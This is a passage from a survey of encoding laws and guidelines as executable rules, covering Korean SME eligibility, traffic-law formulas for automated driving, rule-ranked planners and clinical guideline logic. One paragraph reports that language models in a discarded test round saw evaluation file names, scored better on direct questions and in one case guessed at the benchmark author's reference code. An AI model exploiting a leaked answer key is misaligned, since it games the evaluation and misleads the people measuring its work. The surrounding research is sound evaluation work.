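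The team also asked GPT-4o for working eligibility software. A simple prompt gave incorrect results, and detailed instructions gave partly correct ones. Going from a summary to an outline of the logic to code produced programs that didn't run. The team suggests comparing such output with the test cases and results of existing eligibility systems. This check would be independent of the text, but outsiders can't easily do it because no US government agency publishes its eligibility code as open source.

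### What Korean firms said about themselves

Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, found a field with outside records to check a rule against. Korean law gives tax, procurement and financing benefits to small and medium enterprises (SMEs), and every listed firm states in its annual report whether it is one. The test bed, LexTemporis, holds 10,901 of these reports from 1,677 firms, covering 2015 to 2023, along with every version of the relevant law. Bae, who is not a lawyer, wrote a rule by hand from the law and counted how often it matched the reports.

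During this period, in 2015, Korea replaced size tests based on employees and capital with ceilings on a firm's average revenue. A firm that outgrows its ceiling keeps SME status for a three-year grace period, which it can use only once. Under Article 2 of the decree's addendum, the closing provision on how the change takes effect, firms that were SMEs under the old rules stayed SMEs until 31 March 2018.

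Lawyers call this a transitional provision. It doesn't change the definition of an SME, so a program built from the statute's main text would leave it out even if all the program's ceilings were correct.

The addendum also says that the firms it protects "shall not be deemed SMEs" under the grace provision. This could mean that a firm can't use its grace period during the protected years but gets it afterwards, or that it never gets one. Bae found no court decision or official interpretation that settles the question.

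Suppose a firm's accounting year ends in December. It was an SME under the old rules, and its revenue has been above the 2015 ceiling ever since.

| Annual report filed | New ceiling alone | Addendum, with grace afterwards | Addendum, no grace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Not an SME | SME | SME |
| March 2017 | Not an SME | SME | SME |
| March 2018 | Not an SME | SME | SME |
| March 2019 | Not an SME | SME (grace) | Not an SME |
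| March 2020 | Not an SME | SME (grace) | Not an SME |
| March 2021 | Not an SME | SME (grace) | Not an SME |
| March 2022 | Not an SME | Not an SME | Not an SME |

A bank pricing a loan to this firm in March 2017 would have needed the addendum to get the firm's status right. Two years later, it would have had to form its own view on a question that no court had answered.

For the 2015–2017 reports, a rule with only the new ceilings and the grace period matched 83–86% of disclosures, and adding the addendum raised this to 89–90%. Over all nine years, the full rule matched 89.1%. A program that always answered "SME" would have matched about 66%, since that is the share of disclosures that are "SME".

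The ceilings themselves mattered less. When Bae applied the higher ceilings of 2025 to the earlier years, only 3.5% of decisions about size changed.

### Using the records to test a reading

Bae's rule follows the reading that allows no later grace period. The two readings give different answers for 189 firm-years. The firms' own statements matched Bae's reading in 130 of these and the other reading in 59. Six firms said when their SME status had ended, and all six dates fit Bae's reading. Nine firms kept calling themselves SMEs throughout the disputed years, but eight of them repeated word for word the sentence they had used while the addendum still applied to them, so they may have copied it from the previous year's report.

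The imbalance is real but based on few cases, and small errors in reading the reports once hid it. A program extracted each firm's status from the text, and an audit found that about 2% of its labels were wrong. Before the corrections, the split was 113 to 104. Bae then checked all 189 disclosures by hand and set aside 19 that contained only "not applicable", leaving a split of 111 to 59. A second annotator, who had not seen the labels, got 110 to 60.

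A firm may also have stopped being an SME for an unrelated reason, such as joining a large business group, and its disclosure would still count as support for Bae's reading. Removing firms in officially designated groups hardly changed the split (128 to 59), but Bae had no ownership data for other groups.

Bae also used the disclosures to choose when an ordinary grace period starts, so they are not an independent check on that part of the rule. To test this choice, Bae made it using half of the firms and checked it on the rest, where the chosen start matched 89.2% of disclosures and the alternative matched 86.8%.

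The full rule's results still differ from the records in 1,183 firm-years. In a sample of these, about 32% were firms under the ceiling that said they were not SMEs, probably because they failed an ownership test that the rule omits. Another 27% looked like firms that had used up their grace period before the data begin. Most of the mismatches therefore seem to come from missing facts, and rewording the rule wouldn't fix them. Comparing results with the records tests the rule and its inputs together, so a low score doesn't show which of them is wrong.

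### Four language models write the rule

Bae then had four language models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B) write the rule as code. Some prompts contained no law, and others contained different selections of it. The main comparison, fixed in advance, was between a short list of the right articles for each date and a larger bundle assembled by following references into annexes and addenda. Bae required a difference to appear in at least three of the four models, and none of the 14 comparisons met that standard. The bundle had an advantage in one or two models in eight of the comparisons, and in no model in the other six.

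The measured advantage depended on which answer key Bae used to grade the programs. With Gemini, the bundle beat the short list by 2.1 percentage points when the key was the hand-written rule, but by only 0.6 points when it was the firms' disclosures.

A lead measured against Bae's rule should shrink somewhat when it is measured against the disclosures instead. Where two programs differ, the one that matches Bae's rule also matches the disclosure with probability p, so its expected lead is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, of the original. With p at 0.891, leads should shrink to 78% of their original size, but Gemini's leads over the other prompts shrank to between 28% and 60%. Part of the larger bundle's benefit for Gemini apparently came from reproducing Bae's reading where the firms had reported something else. This analysis was exploratory, and the result was weaker for Opus and absent for GPT-OSS.

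Supplying the addendum could still make a large difference. For firms the addendum protected in 2015, Opus's programs matched 93.5% of disclosures with the bundle and 34.8% with the short list, which lacked the addendum. Gemini did much better than Opus without the addendum. Many of its programs started a three-year grace period based on an input field that recorded whether a firm had been an SME before 2015. This gives the same answer as the addendum through the March 2018 reports. When Bae removed the field, agreement with the disclosures for the protected firms fell from 78% to 51%. A program can therefore match outside records while using the wrong rule, as long as that rule gives the same answers as the right one in the cases on file.

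The model also must not have access to the answer key. Bae discarded a first round of runs after the names of evaluation files appeared in 33 of 78 logs. In a direct-question test from that round, models without legal text named the right revenue ceiling every time, compared with 60% of the time after Bae isolated them. One later response contained notes guessing at "the benchmark author's reference code".

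### American taxes and German hospitals

Two further cases in Bae show that the text in force on a given day can still be the wrong one to apply. For American income tax, Bae generated 2,000 artificial tax returns for 2013 to 2022 and took the answers from TAXSIM, an established research calculator. The tax authority publishes most of each year's amounts the autumn before, so the newest document on the day a person files usually covers the wrong year. Using the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of the returns.

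The models could mostly supply these amounts without being given the law. Gemini's programs came within a dollar of TAXSIM on 97.0% of returns with no law in the prompt and 97.3% with the full bundle. Some of the remaining differences arose because TAXSIM reduces a certain exemption smoothly, while the generated programs reduced it in steps, as the statute requires. Grading programs only on their match with TAXSIM would penalize them for following the statute correctly.

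The German case concerns minimum volumes, the number of times a hospital must perform certain operations each year to keep its permission to do them. Bae compared a threshold rule with 7,845 decisions by health insurers. Here the current text still contained the yearly thresholds in transitional clauses, so a model that read only that text could recover the old values.

The harder problem was the phrase "justified substantial doubts". A hospital forecasts its own number of operations and gets permission on that basis unless the insurers refute the forecast by showing such doubts. The phrase has open texture, so a count of operations can't settle whether it applies. Among hospitals below the threshold and without an exception, 34% kept permission for 2021, 64% for 2022 and 71% for 2023. The phrase stayed the same over those years, but other parts of the rules changed, and from 2022 hospitals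 could cite the pandemic, so Bae doesn't attribute the rise to any one cause.

The threshold rule matched 89.8% of the insurers' decisions, compared with 91.7% for answering "permitted" every time. The rule was still more useful because it identified 85% of the refusals, whereas always answering "permitted" missed all of them. A program can encode the presumption in the hospital's favour and the procedure for refuting it, and leave the question of doubt to a person.

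### What each check can catch

| Check | Can catch | Cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Missing definitions and exceptions; known disputes about meaning | A misreading that the expert shares; plausible code that the expert doesn't test |
| Test cases | Wrong answers in the situations that somebody thought of | Situations nobody thought of; mistakes in the expected answers |
| Comparing independent encodings | Cases that turn on a choice of reading, without any answer key | Errors that all the encodings share; which encoding is right |
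| Outside records | Missing provisions, wrong dates and shared misreadings | Whether the rule, the facts or the record is at fault; situations that have not yet arisen |

Only outside records can expose a misreading shared by everyone who worked on the encoding, but they are the hardest of these to get. A new law has no record of practice, so a company that deploys an agent in the law's first year has to rely on the other three methods. Older laws may have records that nobody has published.

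The checks also work better together. Bae tested the addendum by first encoding both readings, then finding the 189 firm-years on which they differ, and only then looking at what the firms had reported. The readings agree on the other 10,712 firm-years, so those could not help to choose between them. For other laws, a solver could find the cases where readings differ, so that lawyers would know which questions to answer and researchers would know which records to look for.

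### When the practice itself is unlawful

Records show what people did, which may differ from what the law required. Australia's "robodebt" system automatically compared data about welfare recipients and raised debts against those it flagged as overpaid. Witt and colleagues recount that legal errors in the system led to hundreds of thousands of wrong debts and a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. A program tested against those debt notices would have scored well if it repeated the errors.

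Bae accepts that the Korean disclosures have no authority over what the addendum means, but counts them as evidence for two reasons. A firm that reports it is not an SME gives up valuable benefits. It also can't waive the status, so such a report is more likely to be an attempt to apply the rule than a choice. Bae then argues for the same reading from the addendum's wording and purpose. A practising lawyer who reviewed the argument agreed, but recommended that Bae present both readings.

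This reply is fairly convincing for the Korean firms, but it would fail for robodebt, where the government that raised the debts stood to collect the money. How far a record supports a reading depends on who made it and what they had to gain. A court can also reject a reading that good records support. If a Korean court decided that the protected firms do get a grace period after March 2018, many of the 130 disclosures that match Bae's reading would turn out to be mistakes, and Bae's rule would have to change despite its better score.

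## How much of traffic law can be turned into driving constraints?

Drivers break traffic rules so often that recordings of their driving are weak evidence of what the rules require. Esterle and colleagues checked recorded traffic from Germany and China against their formulas for German dual carriageways. In about a quarter of lane changes, the driver left less than the distance the formula required to the car behind. Either many drivers were breaking the rule or the formula was stricter than the law, and the recordings alone don't show which.

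### Rules written by hand

Esterle and colleagues produced six formulas, and they had to supply several numbers that the German code leaves out. The code allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed. A court had set the minimum difference at 10 km/h for trucks, so they used that figure for cars as well. They found no usable figure for "dense" traffic and settled on eight or more vehicles within 20 metres. They also found a conflict in the code. It gives traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway the right of way, but it also requires drivers to let others merge in turn where a lane ends, without making this an exception to the right of way.

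Maierhofer and colleagues formalized motorway rules in 2020 and intersection rules in 2022, according to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025). To define a "sufficient distance", Maierhofer's team drew on court decisions and on a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h, or 50 metres at 100 km/h. Most researchers encode only part of a traffic code. The survey describes encoding a full code and keeping it up to date as daunting.

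*TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) uses a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. This logic adds time intervals to the usual temporal operators, so a formula can require a turn signal during the *t* seconds before overtaking. The test used 50 rules from the German code, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and earlier research. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 72.91% of the formulas right when given two examples that worked through the translation step by step, and 43.75% when the examples showed only a rule and its formula. These percentages correspond to 35 and 21 rules out of 48, presumably the 50 rules minus the two examples.

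Most of the remaining errors were wrong logical connectives. One rule begins "At roundabouts and crossroads", which needs an "or" in logic because no place is both. A formula with "and" would run without error and never apply. Only the two GPT models got the connective right.

Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke did some of the hardest work by hand before the test, merging cross-referenced rules and replacing vague phrases. German law requires drivers to choose a speed at which they have constant control of the vehicle, and the team replaced phrases like this with concrete ones, such as a speed below the maximum limit. A car travelling just under the limit on ice satisfies the new wording but breaks the original rule. The 72.91% is therefore a score for translating simplified law. Work on such translators continues with *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), which translates traffic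 rules into Prolog, the language of the 1986 nationality program.

### Using disagreements to revise a formula

*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) has several language models translate the same rule and uses their disagreements to improve the result. Vernie and Grabmair also searched for cases on which formalizations differ, but *NeuroSTAR* looks for whole traces and then has the models revise their formulas.

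The system starts with the English text and a fixed list of predicates. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 each write two formulas, one with little randomness and one with more. A program checks each formula's syntax and sends back any formula that uses a predicate outside the list. It then converts each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a trace step by step and accepts or rejects it at the end. A program can subtract one automaton from another, so for each candidate formula *i*, with automaton Dᵢ, the system computes two sets of traces:

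- Uᵢ = Dᵢ \ ⋃ⱼ≠ᵢ Dⱼ, the traces that only candidate *i* accepts.
- Vᵢ = (⋃ⱼ≠ᵢ Dⱼ) \ Dᵢ, the traces that candidate *i* rejects and at least one other candidate accepts.

Suppose the text is the bank's authentication rule, one candidate is the precedence formula, and the other three require a new authentication before every transfer. The trace "authenticate, transfer, transfer" is then in U for the precedence formula. A separate language model call judges whether the English rule allows that trace. If the rule doesn't allow it, the model that wrote the formula receives the trace, the judge's reasons and all the candidates, and tries again.

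The process ends when at least three candidates need few corrections and the most typical of them is close in meaning to another, or when all the candidates accept exactly the same traces. If all four contain the same mistake from the start, the judge has nothing to review and the mistake remains. Saha and colleagues accept this risk because, in their tests, the models agreed on a right answer much more often than on a wrong one.

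On existing benchmarks, the revisions helped only a little. For a set of robot instructions, 87.8% of NeuroSTAR's formulas were equivalent to the reference answer, compared with an average of 86.2% when the same models wrote each formula once. After Saha and colleagues removed ambiguous instructions, the figures were 96.4% for NeuroSTAR and 93.4% for the single attempts.

### Virginia's driving code

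Saha and colleagues also tried the system on Virginia's driving code. Its sections average 273 words, compared with nine for the robot instructions, and often refer to one another. The researchers automatically looked up the cross-referenced sections and gave the models their text too. The code had no list of predicates, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write one with 352 entries.

Before any revision, the four candidates had the same meaning for only 25.0% of the Virginia sections, against 86.7% of the robot instructions. Ambiguous law and mistakes by the models may each explain part of this gap. The long list of predicates probably contributes too, since two formulas can count as different because they use different names for nearly the same fact. No instruction in the older benchmarks needs more than five predicates.

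| Stage | Sections |
|---|---|
| Numbered sections in the driving code | 207 |
| Applicable to automated driving, according to earlier research | 114 |
| Without an existing hand-written formula | 108 |
| Candidates converged on a formula | 107 |
| Formula can be violated at all | 106 |
| Reviewers accepted a sample violation | 89 |

The last figure comes from a test in which a program produced one of the shortest traces that violate each final formula. Two of the paper's authors judged whether the trace also violated the section as written, and a third decided when they disagreed. They accepted 89 of the 106 traces, or 84%.

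A formula that matches the law will pass this test, because everything it rejects is a real violation. If a rejected trace turns out to be lawful, the formula is wrong. But a wrong formula can pass too. The test checks one rejected trace and no accepted ones, so it can't detect a formula that is too weak. The bank's precedence formula would pass, because its shortest violation is a transfer with no authentication, which is a real breach. That trace doesn't show that the formula also lets one authentication cover two hundred transfers.

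The 84% is therefore not an accuracy rate. Reviewers accepted a trace only when they were sure, so some of the 17 failures may be correct formulas. Some of the 89 successes are probably wrong. Saha and colleagues don't report how a single model scores on the Virginia code without revision, so the benefit of revising on that code is also unknown.

### Pulling over for an ambulance

Section 46.2-829 applies when an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren and lights on. Other drivers must move to the nearest edge of the roadway, clear of any intersection, then stop and stay there until it has passed, unless a police officer directs otherwise. They must do this "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit". With shorter names for the predicates, NeuroSTAR's formula is:

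□((E ∧ ¬O) → ◇(S ∧ ((S U R) ∨ □S)))

- E: an emergency vehicle is approaching with its siren and lights on.
- O: an officer is directing traffic.
- S: the car has stopped outside any junction, on the shoulder or in the rightmost lane.
- R: E is no longer true, or O is true.

(S U R) ∨ □S requires the car to stay stopped until R becomes true, or until the trace ends if R never does. The S before it means the car must have stopped. The ◇ means this can happen at the current step or any later one. The outer □ applies the duty at every step where an emergency vehicle is approaching and no officer is directing traffic.

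The formula correctly captures the officer's exception and the duty to stay put once stopped. But it represents "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit" only with ◇, which sets no deadline, as with the bank's rule about receipts.

| What happens | Formula | Law |
|---|---|---|
| The car pulls over promptly and waits for the ambulance to pass | Satisfied | Obeyed |
| The car has room to pull over but stops only after the ambulance has squeezed past | Satisfied | Broken |
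| The car blocks the ambulance, then stops in the right-hand lane ten minutes later to let a passenger out | Satisfied | Broken |
| The car has room to pull over but never stops | Violated | Broken |
| The trace ends one second after the siren becomes audible, before the car can stop | Violated | Obeyed |

In the third row, the ambulance is long gone and R is already true when the car stops, so a single moment at a standstill wrongly satisfies the whole formula. In the last row, the formula wrongly fails because it cannot allow for a stop that would have come just after the recording ended.

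A reviewer wouldn't discover the late stop from a sample violation. The shortest trace that violates this formula has a single step, in which an ambulance is approaching and the car is still moving, so it doesn't show whether the car stops too late.

Metric temporal logic could replace ◇ ("eventually") with "within ten seconds", but the law sets no time limit, and a driver in heavy traffic may need longer than one on an empty road. Another fix would be to define a predicate for "the car can now pull over safely" and require the car to start pulling over as soon as it becomes true. This formula would be closer to the law, but the car's software would have to determine at every moment whether pulling over is safe.

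### Aggressive driving as a single predicate

Saha and colleagues found that missing predicates were the main limitation on the Virginia code. Section 46.2-868.1 defines aggressive driving through several kinds of conduct, including speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings. NeuroSTAR's formula for it is:

□¬ego_aggressive_driving

"Ego" is the field's word for the car under control. The formula leaves out all the conditions in the section. It is still hard to fault as logic, and it would probably pass the sample-violation test, since a trace in which the car drives aggressively is obviously a violation. But a monitor can use it only if another program applies the missing conditions to decide what counts as aggressive driving. Engineers also can't use it to generate a separate test for each kind of conduct.

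This vocabulary gap arises because Claude wrote the list of predicates before the other models wrote any formulas, and the system sends back formulas that use anything outside the list. When the list has a single predicate for aggressive driving, using it is the easiest way to get a valid formula. For the same reason, the formulas often left out distances in feet, speeds in miles per hour and rules for named routes or counties. Saha and colleagues suggest improving how the list is made. One option would be to let a model request a new predicate when it can't express a condition, although somebody would then have to connect each new predicate to the car's sensors or map.

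### Finding the rules that apply to a scene

Even with a correct formula for every section of traffic law, a car needs to know which sections apply where it is. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat this as a matching problem in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, a study led from Tongji University in Shanghai. They split four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions, then used a tree of 227 tags, such as "T-intersection", to describe the situations each provision covers.

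For each pair of provision and tag, a model had to determine whether the provision describes a scenario that includes the tag. All the methods used Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no help | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Model fine-tuned on labelled provisions | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
| Model with passages from a standard on driving scenarios | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
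| Model with a written definition for each tag | 0.918 | 0.715 | 0.764 |
| Model with a learned prompt for each tag | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

The F1 scores are lower than the harmonic mean of the recall and precision beside them, probably because they are averages over many provisions. Without help, the model found nearly all the right tags, but about four in five of the tags it chose were wrong. It often matched a provision about traffic lights to "intersection" or "crosswalk", even when the provision mentioned neither.

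Jian and colleagues' method is in the last row. They left the model unchanged and trained a string of 20 artificial tokens for each tag, which the model reads along with the provision. They report a 29.1% improvement over the best competing method, but the rise from 0.513 to 0.804 is 29.1 percentage points, or about 57% in relative terms. Written definitions alone reach 0.764, so most of the gain comes from giving the model separate information about each tag. Training adds only four points.

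Wrong tags have an unexpected effect. The system retrieves a provision only if all of its tags are present in the scene:

K ⊆ Q

K is the set of tags on the provision, and Q is the set of tags on the scene, including broader categories such as "road" for "urban road". If a provision about traffic lights is wrongly tagged "intersection", the system won't retrieve it at a light in the middle of a block. Extra tags therefore make the car miss rules, whereas it applies a rule too widely if a tag is missing. At a precision of 0.193, most provisions would have so many irrelevant tags that the system would seldom retrieve them.

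### From provisions to driving requirements

The model then turned the retrieved provisions into lists of what the car must and must not do. Jian and colleagues reduced 5,897 recorded Chinese traffic scenarios to 896 distinct combinations of tags and wrote the correct requirements for each combination by hand. Their method scored 0.733 for duties and 0.772 for prohibitions, while the best competing methods scored 0.364 and 0.390. The paper's abstract gives these gains as 36.9% and 38.2%, which are again percentage points. The method's scores were roughly double those of its best competitors.

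The scores measure how many words the model's requirements share with the hand-written ones. "Yield to vehicles from the right" and "yield to vehicles from the left" share five of their six words, so they score 0.83, although following the wrong one could cause a crash. A second measure, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, gave 0.592 for duties and 0.675 for prohibitions. Neither measure shows how often a requirement was legally correct. The requirements are also still text, so someone has to turn them into predicates before a monitor can use them.

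Jian and colleagues built a monitor for a field test at a national competition, where 20 automated driving systems drove on real roads among simulated vehicles and pedestrians. The 15 test scenes came from situations in which human drivers often break the rules, but testers can also build scenes from crash reports. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at crosswalks, and 17 of the 20 crossed or straddled lane markings illegally.

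Experts checked the monitor's results and found them accurate. This is better evidence than the word-overlap scores, though for an easier task. The monitor received the positions of the cars and the simulated traffic directly, so it didn't have to recognize a pedestrian or an ambulance from camera images. The paper doesn't report how many violations the monitor missed. The scenes were meant to provoke violations, so the rates don't indicate how often these systems break the law in ordinary traffic.

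### When a car can't obey every rule

Some of the crossings in the field test might be sensible elsewhere. A car that never crosses a solid line could wait for hours behind a broken-down truck. One solution is to write an exception into the rule. The survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll describes a system that forbids crossing a solid line except, with caution, to pass a stalled vehicle. But rules can conflict in many combinations, and Halder, Kiltz and colleagues argue in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) that listing them all in advance is often impractical.

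The alternative is to rank the rules. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses a "rulebook", a finite set of rules ordered by priority, though some may rank equally or have no order between them. Each rule also has a score that measures how far the car violates it. For example, if a car strays up to one metre into the left lane, its score for "stay in lane" can be 1 metre. Designers can rank ethical principles above the law and unwritten road customs below it.

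Halder and colleagues' planner compares possible paths by their scores on the highest-ranked rule, where lower is better. If two paths tie, it compares them on the next rule, and so on. In their example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in lane third.

| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
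| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined score is 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane. The progress score can't exceed 6 and the lane score can't exceed 3, so together they add at most 27 and can never outweigh a collision. The planner can therefore follow the ranking by minimizing this one score. It chooses to pass and return, which breaks the lane rule by the smallest amount that allows progress.

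Rounding the scores into bands prevents a trivial difference on one rule from making every lower-ranked rule irrelevant. Before rounding, the path that gets furthest beats the second path in the table because its progress is slightly better. After rounding, they tie on progress and the time each spends outside the lane decides between them, so the choice of bands can change which path wins.

The ranking matters even more. If staying in lane ranked above progress, waiting behind the vehicle would be the best path in the table. Halder and colleagues use such an order in their larger experiment, which ranks staying in lane sixth of 12 rules and keeping to the schedule last. Under that order, the car in the example would probably wait. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks the rule against crossing solid lines above the one for dashed lines, and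 in one of its scenarios the car halts because changing lanes would break a higher-ranked rule than stopping would. Engineers chose these orders, and a traffic code may not supply one, as the German conflict over merging shows.

Violation scores can also handle "as quickly as conditions permit". Halder and colleagues' ambulance rule requires the car to be slow and over to one side at every step when an ambulance is close, not just eventually. A strict monitor would fail almost every car, since no car can move over instantly. The planner instead measures how far the car is from complying and for how long, and looks for the smallest total. A car that could pull over now but waits a minute gets a worse score, so no one has to choose a deadline.

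### Breaches that start earlier

A planner can also cause a conflict by not looking far enough ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck on a two-lane road, with a no-overtaking sign ahead. The car complies at every step until it nears the sign, and by then it may have no room to finish overtaking or to move back. Halder and colleagues' planner looks three seconds ahead, which may be too short in such a case.

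*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns from past traces how likely the car is to move from one situation to another. During a drive, it estimates the probability that the car will stay within the formalized traffic rules and raises an alert when that probability falls below a threshold. At a setting that produced no false alarms, its longest warning across the tested scenarios was 15.84 seconds.

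### Who approves a deliberate violation

Ranking the rules determines what the car does, but it doesn't make a violation lawful. If the law allows drivers to cross a solid line to pass a stopped vehicle, an accurate formula includes that exception, so the planner has no violation to minimize. If the law has no such exception, a human driver might plead necessity, the defence that breaking a rule prevented a greater harm. A car can record which rule it broke and which higher-ranked rule it was following, but a court might not accept that as a justification.

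Halder and colleagues propose that a safety operator or a separate verification program approve each deliberate traffic violation before the car commits it. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. They tested their planner only in simulation, where it took 0.38 seconds on average to find a path. A person has time to decide when the car is already stopped behind a broken-down truck, but only a program could approve the violation in time when the car has to swerve at 100 km/h.

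## What happens when clinical guidelines are turned into executable rules?

Doctors also depart from written rules, often rightly. Clinical guidelines contain advice for a typical patient, and a doctor decides whether it suits a particular one. An agent that renews prescriptions or orders scans needs more exact instructions.

### What a recommendation contains

*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extracts five things from each recommendation: the patients it covers, the clinical condition, the recommended action, any exceptions and the strength of the evidence. A checker can test whether an agent followed "offer a scan" by looking for an order, but it can't test "consider a scan" this way, because an agent that considers a scan and decides against it may leave nothing in the trace. This distinction can also be lost when a guideline is translated into rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution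 of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) reports that nine of 111 faulty machine-written rules changed the strength or direction of the advice, for example by turning "should be considered" into a firm recommendation.

Specialists had to write every rule by hand in the early rule languages, Arden Syntax and PROforma. An Arden Syntax module might look up a patient's latest kidney result and raise an alert if it is too low for the patient to take metformin, a diabetes drug. PROforma would divide the same work into linked tasks.

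The finished rules were hard to share. Arden Syntax had no shared data model, as Xie and Du note, so each hospital had to connect "latest kidney result" to the place where its own system stored that number. Clinical Quality Language, a newer standard that American quality programmes use, works with several common data formats, but experts still have to translate a guideline's prose into its logic and match each term to a standard medical code.

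The rules also go out of date. *Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues, 2025) reports that an alliance of American cancer centres maintains nearly 90 guidelines and updated them more than 200 times in one year. Rules often depend on one another, so changing one can mean retesting many. Hospitals adopt updates at different times and interpret some recommendations differently, so a rule that is right in one hospital may be wrong in another.

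### British cancer guidelines as logic programs

In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model Using Large Language Models*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to translate clinical guidelines into an executable model. They used recommendations on diagnosing and staging pancreatic and lung cancer from NICE, which issues clinical guidance for England and Wales.

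Their method has two stages. In the first, the model lists the medical terms in the guideline, defines predicates that connect them, and writes rules in answer set programming, a relative of Prolog. In the second, the model reads a description of a patient and lists the facts that the rules mention. A solver then works out which recommendations apply. One of the generated rules comes to this:

consider an urgent CT scan if age ≥ 60 and weight loss and at least one of seven symptoms

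The seven symptoms include back pain, nausea and new-onset diabetes. The rule correctly applies the guideline's age criterion, "aged 60 and over", although a worked example in the prompt wrongly used "> 60", which excludes people who are exactly 60.

Three clinicians compared each rule with the original text. When the model worked in steps, they rated 54.8% of its lung cancer translations fully correct on average. The pancreatic cancer translations scored higher, but all six worked examples in the prompt came from the pancreatic recommendations, so lung cancer is the fairer test. When the model wrote the lung cancer rules in a single step, the clinicians rated 58.2% fully correct, which is not significantly different. Working in steps left fewer recommendations untranslated.

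Most faulty rules had lost a detail, such as the word "urgent". The model also had trouble with the order of actions. One recommendation is to offer a particular CT scan before draining the bile duct, which is the precedence pattern from the bank example. The model consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate action, so the rule could not require the scan to come first. Other statements, such as one that every regional cancer alliance should have rapid access to a type of scan, produced no rule because they concern the health service and not a patient.

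The team then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 short case descriptions written by oncologists. The program made 66 recommendations, and 59 were right, a precision of 0.894. It should have made 77, so it found 59 of 77, a recall of 0.766. The F1 score was 0.825. The cases activated only about 64% of the rules.

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of these errors to patient facts that the model missed or added, not to the rules, but the evidence for this is incomplete. Recommendation 1.1.5 in the guideline accounted for seven of the 18 missed recommendations. The model may have repeatedly missed a fact that this rule needs, but a fault in the rule could produce the same pattern.

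### A missing blood test

Missing facts cause trouble even when the model reads the record perfectly. Xie and Du cite two rules about metformin and eGFR, a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter. One prohibits the drug when eGFR is below 30, and the other advises avoiding it below 45. Suppose a clinic combines them for an agent that renews prescriptions. The agent refuses if eGFR is below 30, refers the request to a doctor if it is from 30 up to 45, and renews if it is 45 or higher.

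A programmer could write this starting from either end:

- Program A: if eGFR < 30, refuse; otherwise, if eGFR < 45, refer; otherwise, renew.
- Program B: if eGFR ≥ 45, renew; otherwise, if eGFR ≥ 30, refer; otherwise, refuse.

The two programs give the same result for every possible number. But the patient may never have had the test, and the software may treat any comparison with a missing number as false.

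| eGFR in the record | Program A | Program B | Program with "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | Renew | Renew | Renew |
| 38 | Refer | Refer | Refer |
| 25 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| No result | Renew | Refuse | Request the test |

Program A classifies the untested patient as healthy, which could be dangerous. Program B rules out the drug for everyone who hasn't had the test. The guideline supports neither result, and a reviewer who ran the programs only on complete records would never see the difference.

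The remedy is to let a predicate be true, false or unknown. The program can still decide when the missing fact makes no difference. If the clinic also refuses metformin to anyone on dialysis, the condition for refusal becomes "eGFR below 30 or on dialysis". For a dialysis patient this is true at any eGFR, so the agent can refuse without waiting for a test. For a patient who isn't on dialysis, the condition stays unknown until the result arrives.

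In the NICE rules, each condition is either true or false. One rule is to offer a scan to people with pancreatic abnormalities but no jaundice, with the jaundice condition written as `not have("jaundice")`. The solver treats this as satisfied whenever jaundice is absent from the list of facts, even if nobody examined the patient for it. The 1986 nationality program had the same kind of flaw in how it handled abandoned newborns. The model also extracted "jaundice" and "obstructive jaundice" as separate terms. Unless another rule connects them, a patient whose facts mention only obstructive jaundice counts as having no jaundice. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital would need to distinguish absent, unknown and explicitly denied conditions.

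A third value, "unknown", helps only if the model uses it. Al-Dajani and colleagues built a system whose model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to questions about a patient's record. When asked whether one patient was past menopause, the model answered "yes" because she was over 50. The reviewing doctor changed this to "unknown" because the record didn't contain enough evidence.

If the agent treated everything that a record omits as "unknown", it would keep asking questions with obvious answers, because doctors seldom write down every symptom that a patient doesn't have. Designers have to decide, for each predicate, whether an omission counts as "no". That may be reasonable when a thorough examination note omits a rare symptom, but not when a record omits a blood test.

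### Letting code choose the treatment

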